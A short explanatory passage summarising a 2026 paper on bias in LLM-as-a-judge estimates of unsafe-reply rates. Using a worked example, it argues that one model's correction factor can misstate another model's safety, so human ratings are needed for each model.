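*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are compared, the same correction may not suit both equally well. Suppose a judge overstates the share of unsafe replies by four points for model A and by one point for model B. A developer who applied A's correction to both would make B look three points safer than it is. People therefore need to rate a sample of replies from each model.
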